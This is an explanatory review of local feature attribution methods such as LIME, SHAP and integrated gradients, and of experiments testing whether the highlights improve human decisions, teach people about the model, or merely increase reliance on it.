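# Do local feature attributions help people use a model without teaching them how it works?

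## What is a local feature attribution, and what would it mean for one to teach?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a hotel review, into an output, usually a label and a probability. A neural network can use thousands or even billions of numerical parameters to do this, and reading them tells a person almost nothing about why a particular input received its label. The field of explainable AI tries to make such outputs understandable to people. One of its most common tools is the *local feature attribution*, a set of scores that show how much each part of a single input contributed to the model's output. The parts may be words, patches of an image or columns in a table. A *saliency map* displays the scores as a heatmap or highlighting over an image or text.

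These scores are local, unlike a *global explanation*, which describes how a model behaves across inputs, for instance by listing the words it weighs most. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that the two suit different needs. An applicant who wants to know why a bank turned down her loan needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias in the bank's model needs a global one. Yet a person who works with local attributions all day sees hundreds of them, so we might expect them to learn something about the model over time. This learning is separate from any help the attributions give with the case on the screen, but the two are easy to confuse because the same highlights might do either.

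### Scoring two words in a review

Suppose a website runs a classifier that estimates the probability that a hotel review is fake. (The numbers here are invented.) One review contains the words "luxury" and "amazing", and the classifier gives it a 0.80 probability of being fake. If "luxury" is deleted and the classifier is run again, the probability falls to 0.62. If only "amazing" is deleted, it falls to 0.70. The drops, 0.18 and 0.10, are the two words' scores. A moderator would see "luxury" highlighted in deep red and "amazing" in a paler shade.

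Researchers do use scores this simple. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) scored words by omission for one of the explanation methods they tested. They set a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) to zero and recorded how much the output changed.

The scores describe one model's behaviour on one review. They do not show that "luxury" counts towards "fake" in other reviews, or that people who write fake reviews favour the word. The scores may also fail to add up. Suppose deleting both words together brings the probability down to 0.40. The joint drop is then 0.40, but the two separate drops add up to only 0.28, because each word partly makes up for the absence of the other. Omission scores leave the remaining 0.12 unassigned, and much of the technical literature is about how to assign it.

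### How the main methods compute the scores

Many of the best-known methods share one form, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named additive feature attribution. The explanation is itself a small model,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if part $i$ of the input is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is that part's score, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. The methods differ in how they find the scores.

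LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain the verdict on the hotel review, LIME makes a large number of copies with random words missing and runs the classifier on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with two missing words counts for more than a copy with twenty. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. For images the procedure is the same, except that LIME greys out patches of similar pixels where it would otherwise delete words. Formally, it looks for

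$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate linear model from the class $G$, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is its list of ones and zeros. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any $g$ with more than $K$ words, so the user sees a short list. Solving this exactly takes too long, so they first pick $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those words by least squares.

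LIME only needs to be able to run the classifier, which is a large part of its appeal. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a 1,000-tree random forest on a 2016 laptop and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Its weakness is that it relies on a linear model. If the classifier's output is highly nonlinear even among close copies of the review, there may be no linear model with much *faithfulness*, meaning accuracy about what drove the output. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that faithfulness near one input does not imply faithfulness elsewhere, since words that matter in one review may not matter in general.

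Lundberg and Lee's own proposal, SHAP, starts from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction looks forbidding, but the idea is simple: add the features one at a time, note how far the output moves when feature $i$ joins, and average that movement over every possible order. In the hotel review, hold the other words fixed. If "luxury" joins first, it moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.70, and if it joins second, from 0.62 to 0.80, so its score is the average of 0.30 and 0.18, which is 0.24.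 "Amazing" gets the average of 0.22 and 0.10, which is 0.16. The scores now add up to 0.40, the whole distance, and the unassigned 0.12 has gone half to each word.

In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in $S$, and the starting value $\phi_0$ is its average output. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given definition of an absent feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the starting value sum to the model's output, features missing from the input score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties, but different weights make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee named that version Kernel SHAP.

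In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the model's weight on the feature times the difference between the feature's value and its average. A feature whose value is near average therefore scores close to zero even if the model weighs it heavily. That score is a sensible explanation of why this case differs from the average one, but a user who takes it to mean that the model ignores the feature has learned something false about the model.

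LIME and Kernel SHAP treat the model as a sealed box. Anyone with access to the inside of a neural network can use gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input value. They are cheap to compute, but they go wrong where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

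$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the path to $x=2$ and 0 for the second half. The integral is 0.5, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the full change in output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. For images the baseline is often a black picture, and for text it can be an embedding of zeros.

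Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to produce a heatmap over an image. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer and computes gradients, which measure how sensitive the score for a chosen class, say "cat", is to each feature map. It averages the gradients over the grid to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero, so that only the regions that raise the "cat" score remain. The heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 cells in two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used), but it depends on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights whichever animal the chosen class names.

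These methods can disagree even when none of them contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), traces many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, above all what an absent feature means and which reference the method compares the input with. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same ordering of features). So two people who study the same model through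 different attributions may form different beliefs about it, and some of what each has learned will be about the attribution method.

### Four ways to be better off

The claim that attributions "help users" could refer to at least four outcomes. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task while seeing the model's output or its explanation. *Reliance* is how often the person accepts the model's output, and *overreliance* is accepting it when it is wrong. *Model understanding* is the ability to predict, alter or describe the model's behaviour on new inputs. *Task knowledge* is the ability to do the task, such as spotting a fake review, without the model.

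A hypothetical moderator checks hotel reviews with the classifier's verdict beside each one. The classifier is right on 80 of every 100 reviews. She accepts 68 of the correct verdicts and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so she agrees with the classifier 76 times. She decides 80 reviews correctly, counting the 68 correct verdicts she accepts and the 12 wrong ones she overrules. Her employer then turns on the highlights.

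Perhaps the highlights draw her eye to telling phrases she used to skim, and she judges those phrases by what she already knew about hotels. She now accepts 72 of the classifier's correct verdicts and only 4 of its mistaken ones, so she still agrees with it 76 times but decides 88 reviews correctly. Only her assisted performance has improved, and she drops back to 80 when the highlights are removed.

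Or perhaps the highlights only make the verdicts look well founded. She accepts 88 verdicts, 74 correct and 14 mistaken, and still decides 80 reviews correctly. She relies on the classifier more without becoming more accurate, and some of that added reliance is overreliance. The highlights would probably look like a success in a survey of how much she trusted the system.

Or she may notice that the classifier marks nearly every review containing "luxury" as fake, and so be able to predict its verdicts. This may not help her discount the bad ones, because knowing what a verdict is based on does not tell her whether this particular guest stayed in the hotel. She may go on accepting and rejecting verdicts exactly as before.

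Task knowledge can also grow by itself. While reading the highlighted passages, she may notice that fake reviews seldom mention small faults in the room, yet still not know which words the classifier weighs. If the classifier was already catching the fakes she can now catch herself, her results at work will improve only when the system is down.

The separation matters because experiments often measure one outcome and their readers infer another. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that when wrong explanations lowered the joint accuracy of people and AI in earlier studies, the drop could have come from changes in trust or reliance, with no change in comprehension. Understanding a model also involves more than one ability. In their own experiment with 200 participants, some people predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the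 wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

### Testing what someone has learned about a model

Researchers usually measure how well a person understands a model by testing whether the person can predict its behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two such tests. In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output on an input, whether or not that output would be correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input and the model's output and says what would have to change for the output to be different. Hase and Bansal made this second test easier to run at scale by asking the person to predict the model's output on an edited version of the input after seeing the original input and output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's version to evaluate explanations of large language models.

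For the moderator, a counterfactual item might be the earlier review with "luxury" and "amazing" removed. The right answer is "genuine", since the classifier gives the edited review only a 0.40 chance of being fake. If she had subtracted the two words' omission scores from the original 0.80, she would have gotten 0.52 and answered "fake". Subtracting their Shapley scores instead would have led her to answer "genuine".

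In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, people see the explanation while they predict the model's output. With attributions, this invites *leakage*, where the explanation gives away that output. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation comes with the model's predicted probability, so a participant can read off the answer. Leaving out the number does not prevent leakage if the colours also reveal the output, with red for "fake" and blue for "genuine". A worthless explanation method could use this code to colour only the first word of every review. People who saw the colouring would predict the classifier's output perfectly while knowing nothing about the classifier. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection to simulation tests that leave the explanation visible.

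Leakage is a matter of degree. Baer and colleagues kept a heatmap on the screen during their test, but it marked the part of a time series that a decision rested on, and they argue that participants still needed some grasp of the rule to name the decision. A counterfactual test with the explanation in view also leaks less, because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output the person already knows. Such tests measure how well someone can use an attribution that is in front of them, which is worth knowing but is a form of assistance. A test of learning has to be an *unaided test*, taken with the explanations removed.

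In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted again without being able to look back. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs on which the model was right exactly half the time, so that a person who knew only the true answers would score at chance. Otherwise, if a classifier were right 80% of the time, a person could match its output on 80% of the inputs by always giving the true answer, and the moderator who had learned to spot fakes would seem to understand the classifier.

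Colin and colleagues objected that the same people always saw the examples without explanations first and with them second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They trained separate groups instead, hid the explanations at the test, and compared the groups with a ratio:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}.$$

The numerator is the accuracy with which people predict the outputs of the model $f$ after studying $K$ examples with explanations, and the denominator is the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without them. If these were 72% and 60%, the ratio would be 1.2. A third group saw an uninformative heatmap, to control for the possibility that any colourful overlay makes people look harder.

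Saying that learning "lasts" is also ambiguous, because an unaided test can be *immediate*, in the same session as the explanations, or *delayed* by days or more. A good score on an immediate test shows that the person retained something after the explanations were gone, but not that they would still remember it days later. Colin and colleagues' participants spent roughly five to eight minutes on the whole task. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) measured understanding before, during and after a learning phase. They removed the explanations for the final test but gave it in the same session, and they designed the learning phase around immediate use of what people had just seen, without expecting long-term retention. People may forget even within one session, since some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble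 retaining their insights between the learning phase and the test.

### Why expect attributions to teach at all?

The people who invented these methods hoped they would teach. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users several representative predictions with their explanations to give them a global understanding of the model, and their experiment with a classifier of huskies and wolves gave the idea some support. Selvaraju and colleagues also thought explanations could teach people about the task. They suggested that once AI is much stronger than people at something, as in chess or Go, the purpose of explanations becomes "machine teaching", in which people learn from the machine to make better decisions.

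Research in psychology gives some independent support. Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, reviewed evidence that explanations fit new information into a person's existing beliefs in a way that helps them generalize. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization*, tested a version of this idea in three experiments and found that people learning artificial categories were more likely to discover the broad rule behind them when prompted to explain as they went. The comparison groups described the items, thought aloud or studied freely, so the benefit does not seem to come merely from paying attention or putting things into words. Colin and colleagues use this research to justify their test. They reason that if explanations help people find rules that carry over to new cases, then people who have studied a model's attributions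 should predict it better on inputs they have never seen.

These results may not carry over to attributions, however, because Williams and Lombrozo's learners produced explanations, while the user of a saliency map receives one. The map is also less than an explanation in the psychologists' sense, since it shows which parts of the input mattered but leaves the user to work out the rule. It could help or hinder her in doing so. Highlighting five words in a sixty-word review narrows down what the classifier might have responded to, which makes the rule much easier to find. But the highlights could also look like a finished answer and lead her to skip explaining the output to herself, and in the experiments the effort of explaining was what helped.

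Explaining can also mislead learners. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *The Hazards of Explanation* that it pushes them towards broad patterns, which hinders learning when those patterns have exceptions. Patterns in a complex classifier's behaviour are likely to have many exceptions, which is one reason local scores may not teach people how the model works. For example, a moderator who concludes from ten highlighted reviews that "luxury" means "fake" will mispredict the classifier on every review in which a neighbouring word cancels the effect of "luxury".

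## Do people decide better while the attribution is on the screen?

Attributions might be worth showing even if nobody learned anything from them. The employer of our hotel-review moderator mostly cares how many reviews she judges correctly, and the highlights can stay on her screen for as long as she has the job. To find out whether they help, an experimenter needs three versions of the task: the person working alone, the person with the model's output, and the person with the output and the attribution. If $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies in these three versions, then

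$$A_2 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1).$$

The left-hand side is the employer's total gain from the system. It can be large even if the attribution is useless, because a good model's predictions help on their own. Only the last term, $A_2 - A_1$, measures what the attribution adds.

In a well-known study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists used recorded surgical data to judge the risk of dangerously low blood oxygen. They did better with a model and its SHAP scores than when they relied on their own knowledge. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody in that study saw the model's prediction without the scores. The result is therefore good evidence that the model helped, but it doesn't show whether the SHAP scores added anything.

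### Fake reviews and faulty circuit boards

One of the largest gains comes from an experiment on a task like the moderator's. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fakes written by crowdworkers. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the rest correctly. Other crowdworkers then judged whether the remaining reviews were genuine. Each version of the task had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each.

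People who saw only the text scored 51.1%, no better than guessing. Those who also saw the classifier's label scored 61.9%. Accuracy rose to 72.5% when people saw both the label and an attribution heatmap that shaded the ten most heavily weighted words. The heatmap added 10.6 percentage points, almost as much as the label had.

People probably weren't reading the blue words and weighing the evidence. The colours showed how much a word mattered but not whether it counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". When people saw the heatmap without the label, they did only slightly better than chance. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the three training examples that everyone saw first, so they suggest tutorials.

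Agreement with the classifier explains most of the gain. People with the label and the heatmap followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews. Suppose someone followed it that often but chose the occasions at random. Her expected accuracy would be

$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 0.71,$$

which is within two points of what Lai and Tan observed. The participants were at chance by themselves and the classifier was not, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their scores. Lai and Tan found two other things that did so. Telling people that the classifier was about 87% accurate, with no heatmap at all, raised their accuracy to 74.6%. Colouring ten words at random also raised agreement, to 73.4%. The real heatmap still produced significantly more agreement than the random one, so the choice of words did make some difference.

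The best evidence from people doing their own jobs comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. The only difference between the groups was that one also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Nobody worked without the score, so the experiment measures $A_2 - A_1$ but not how much the score itself helped.

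The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards passed. The average worker with a heatmap caught about 26 of the 28 defects, compared with 23 for a worker without one, and wrongly rejected about one good board instead of eight. The standard error that Senoner and colleagues report implies a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12 percentage points for the gain. Workers with a heatmap were no slower, at about five seconds per image in both groups.

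In a second experiment, in 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Again, all of them saw a score and some also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without, and the interval for the difference was roughly 1 to 8 points. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. I calculate from these rates that the radiologists with heatmaps wrongly flagged about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays, and the others about 14.

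Most of the accuracy that the heatmaps added was accuracy people could have had by following the model's score. If the factory workers had simply rejected every board that scored below 90, their balanced accuracy would have been 95.6%, seven points higher than that of the workers without heatmaps. The radiologists without heatmaps were three points below their model's 82.2%. However, nobody had told the participants how accurate the score was, and Senoner and colleagues did not test whether telling them would have worked as well as the heatmaps. There is also some sign that the factory workers with heatmaps did more than follow the score. 73% of them did better than the model, and as a group they overruled more of its mistakes and accepted more of its correct scores than the workers without heatmaps.

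The factory heatmap was also an unusually helpful kind of attribution. It marked where a board deviated from a faultless one, so a worker who saw a low score knew where to look. Senoner and colleagues say the heatmap carries no extra information from the AI's perspective, because the predictions were identical in both groups. But a person with ten seconds per board learns much more from the location of a suspected defect than from a single number. The heatmap's unusual helpfulness is not a problem if the aim is to catch faulty boards, but it is a reason to doubt that a list of SHAP scores beside a loan application would help as much.

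### No clear gain over the output alone

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran all three versions of the task with 300 crowdworkers. Some used census data to predict whether a person had a high income, and others predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The explanations were "anchors", short rules that give conditions under which the model's prediction stays the same whatever the person's other details are. Anchors are local explanations, but they don't give features scores, so the experiment is indirect evidence about attributions.

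On the census task, people who saw the prediction and the rule did significantly better than people working alone (p < 0.001). So did people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.01), and these two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, no group differed significantly from any other. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the prediction-only group, they could have drawn the "reasonable but flawed" conclusion that explanations improve decisions.

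The census task left plenty of room for improvement, since the model was right about 84% of the time and only one of the 100 people who saw its predictions beat it. Yet the rules, unlike Lai and Tan's heatmap, did not make people follow the model more often. This may be because Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right. People who get this feedback can learn how good the model is, and may then rely less on an explanation to judge it.

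Two experiments on payment fraud come closer to testing ordinary attributions in ordinary work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional analysts who reviewed transactions for an online retailer. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gave each transaction a risk score. The analysts saw only transactions with middling scores, where the model was uncertain. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. Each listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

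The analysts were right on 62.0% of transactions with the raw data alone. With the risk score added, their accuracy fell to 51.0%, in a sample where guessing would give 50%. Adding attributions raised it to between 56.5% and 59.7%, depending on the method. So the attributions seem to have recovered some of the accuracy lost with the score, while still leaving the analysts less accurate than with no model at all. Even that partial recovery is uncertain, because no attribution method differed significantly from the score alone at the lenient 10% level Jesus and colleagues used.

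Amarasinghe and colleagues reran Jesus and colleagues' experiment with the same three analysts because they thought its design differed too much from the analysts' real work. In the original experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent, but the real rate among reviewed transactions was 15%. The analysts had to approve or decline each transaction, though at work they could pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague. The experiment also measured accuracy, which counts a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one, and declining a legitimate purchase the same as approving a fraudulent one.

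The new design restored the real fraud rate and the option to escalate, used 500 transactions per version, and replaced accuracy with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the costs that Amarasinghe and colleagues settled on after consulting the analysts, it comes to

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}},$$

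where $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the value of legitimate orders that the analyst declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of fraudulent orders that she approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 in the denominator includes the future business that a satisfied customer brings. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300 on this measure, while declining a legitimate one costs $80.

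The change matters because accuracy is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any version of the experiment. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were worth the same on average, her regret would be about 13%, worse than theirs in any version.

Regret was 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the risk score, and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the score and an attribution. None of these differences was significant. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2% when the score was added, but stayed between 80.9% and 83.2% with attributions. The clearest effect was on speed, as the score cut the average decision from 79 seconds to 51 and the attributions raised it to between 58 and 67.

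Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested two placebos. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed features with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. Regret was 9.0% and 9.7%, about the same as with real attributions. The analysts could tell that something was wrong, since they rated the information much lower, but they seem to have based their decisions mostly on the transaction itself.

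This null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If we treat the decisions as independent, the difference in accuracy between the three real attribution methods together and the score alone has a 95% interval of roughly minus 4 to plus 4 points. There were also only three analysts, and they went through the versions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts became better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on.

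The results of the two fraud experiments differ less on attributions than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write, in both the preprint and the published version, that the earlier study found a statistically significant increase in accuracy from explanations. Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported higher accuracy but said that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. The results differ much more on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in one experiment and raised it by nearly 6 in the other.

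Heatmaps affected neither accuracy nor confidence in a later study of image matching, *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The study used a search engine that helps analysts identify hotel rooms in photographs to fight human trafficking. Given a photograph, it returns similar ones from a database, and the user decides which of them shows the same hotel. Everyone in the experiment saw these results, and one group could also turn on a heatmap showing which regions of two photographs led the model to rate them as similar.

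This experiment was small. Wazzan and colleagues calculated they needed 50 people to detect a medium-sized effect but analysed 45, each of whom completed four searches. They also excluded seven people who had access to the heatmaps but never used them. This makes the result harder to interpret, because people who choose to open an explanation may differ from those who don't, and the comparison group had no such choice.

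### What separates the gains from the nulls?

The experiments with comparable figures look like this. All numbers are percentages, and the two rows for Senoner and colleagues give balanced accuracy.

| Experiment | Person alone | With output | With output and attribution | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | 51.1 | 61.9 | 72.5 | 87 |
| Senoner and colleagues, circuit boards | not tested | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
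| Senoner and colleagues, chest X-rays | not tested | 79.1 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| Jesus and colleagues, half fraudulent | 62.0 | 51.0 | 56.5–59.7 | not reported |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, 15% fraudulent | 76.6 | 82.2 | 80.9–83.2 | not reported |

The differences between the rows are more informative than a single average of the fourth column minus the third. That average would mix crowdworkers with radiologists, and blue words with maps of suspected defects, and it would depend mainly on which tasks researchers happened to choose.

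How far the model outperforms its user seems to matter a great deal. In all three experiments with clear gains, people who saw only the output did worse than the model would have alone, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more. The fraud analysts had less to gain from this, because they saw only transactions for which the model's output was uncertain. But the census task shows that outperforming the user is not enough. The attribution must also change how often people follow the model, or which of its outputs they follow.

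How much attributions help may depend on what people already know about the model. In Lai and Tan's study, a sentence about the classifier's accuracy helped slightly more than the heatmap did, and Senoner and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate their models were. When people received feedback on each decision, as in the census task, the explanation added no detectable benefit. If this pattern is real, some of the benefit that researchers credit to attributions comes from giving people any reason to trust a good model, and there are easier ways to do that. Testing this would require an experiment that combines heatmaps with accurate information about the model.

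Expertise explains the differences between these results less well than one might expect. Senoner and colleagues note that non-experts typically lack the domain knowledge to use explanations as experts do, but when they repeated the circuit-board experiment with crowdworkers, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The fraud analysts were professionals doing something close to their real job, yet the explanations gave them no measurable benefit. Perhaps experts benefit less when they already know which parts of a case to examine. Amarasinghe and colleagues similarly suggest that the risk score may have reflected signals the analysts would have found themselves.

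Whether explanations help seems to depend more on the type of task. In the published version of their paper, Alufaisan and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, explanations helped people judge the fat content of pictured meals and the honesty of hotel reviews, but did not help with loans, reoffending, house prices or incomes. The successful experiments had also asked people to choose between two answers, which could have caused the benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues therefore combined a two-way choice with tables of personal data and still found no benefit, which suggests that the material, rather than the answer format, explains the earlier successes. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, likewise describes an experiment in which scores for individual features improved neither accuracy nor agreement with the model.

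Attributions may help more with images and text because people can sometimes check what an attribution points to. A worker who sees a red patch on an image of a circuit board can compare that area with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that the time since the last transaction raised the risk score has nothing comparable to check. She already had the correct time, and the attribution does not help her decide whether it indicates fraud in this case.

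Being able to check an attribution isn't enough to make it useful either. Wazzan and colleagues' participants could easily inspect the regions that their heatmaps marked. In one example, the heatmap highlights the decorative scarves on two hotel beds, and a close look shows that their stripes differ. But people comparing two bedrooms will probably look at the beds anyway, whereas a tiny fault on a crowded circuit board is easy to miss. If so, an attribution would help most when it directs people to evidence that they would otherwise overlook but can judge once they see it. This explanation fits the factory study well and the X-ray study fairly well, but not the hotel reviews, where people couldn't judge the highlighted words and gained by deferring to the classifier. The moderator can't verify anything from a highlight on "luxury", but she could decide for herself if the highlight were on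 a mention of a rooftop pool that the hotel doesn't have.

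## Do attributions help users notice the model's errors, or only make them agree with it?

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone catch an error. Without highlights, our hotel-review moderator accepts 68 of the classifier's 80 correct verdicts (85%) and 8 of its 20 wrong ones (40%). Suppose the highlights make her ten percentage points more likely to accept any verdict. She then accepts 76 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones. She decides 86 reviews correctly instead of 80, but she is no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

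Let $p$ be the share of cases on which the model is right, $a_r$ the share of its correct outputs that a person accepts, and $a_w$ the share of its wrong outputs that she accepts, which is her rate of overreliance. If the task has only two possible answers, overruling a wrong output always gives the right one, so her accuracy is

$$A = p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w).$$

When both acceptance rates rise by $\delta$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\,\delta$, which is positive if the model is right more than half the time. We therefore need to measure whether people notice errors by the difference $a_r - a_w$, which we can call discernment. The moderator's discernment is 45 points both before and after she starts accepting more of the model's verdicts. If the highlights had instead led her to accept 72 correct verdicts and only 4 wrong ones, her discernment would have risen to 70 points.

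People in Lai and Tan's experiment who saw both the label and the heatmap accepted about 79% of the classifier's correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones. We calculated these rates from the participants' accuracy and how often they agreed with the classifier. So despite their large gain in accuracy, they could barely tell when the classifier was wrong.

Some experiments can't measure whether explanations help people notice the model's errors, because they include no errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct ($p = 1$), so any increase in agreement was also an increase in accuracy. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend that future studies include AI errors.

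### Splitting the results by whether the model was right

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. Each person judged 50 reviews, chosen so that the classifier was right on 84% of them, about as often as people working alone. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer. To give them a reason to do more than copy the classifier, they were also offered a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't reach by simply following it. One group saw the classifier's answer and confidence, and another also saw LIME highlights on the words that favoured the answer. Each version had about 100 participants.

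On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the classifier's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlights added. Highlights made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the beer or book reviews. But on the beer reviews, people with highlights did better when the classifier was right and worse when it was wrong, so their average barely changed. The same happened on law-school admission questions, where Bansal and colleagues used short written arguments instead of attributions, so the problem is not limited to highlighting.

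On the book reviews, however, highlights improved performance by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes there were easy to spot, and that participants learned from them to rely on it less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. The classifier made only eight errors in each set of 50 reviews, the same eight for everyone, so these results may depend a good deal on those particular reviews.

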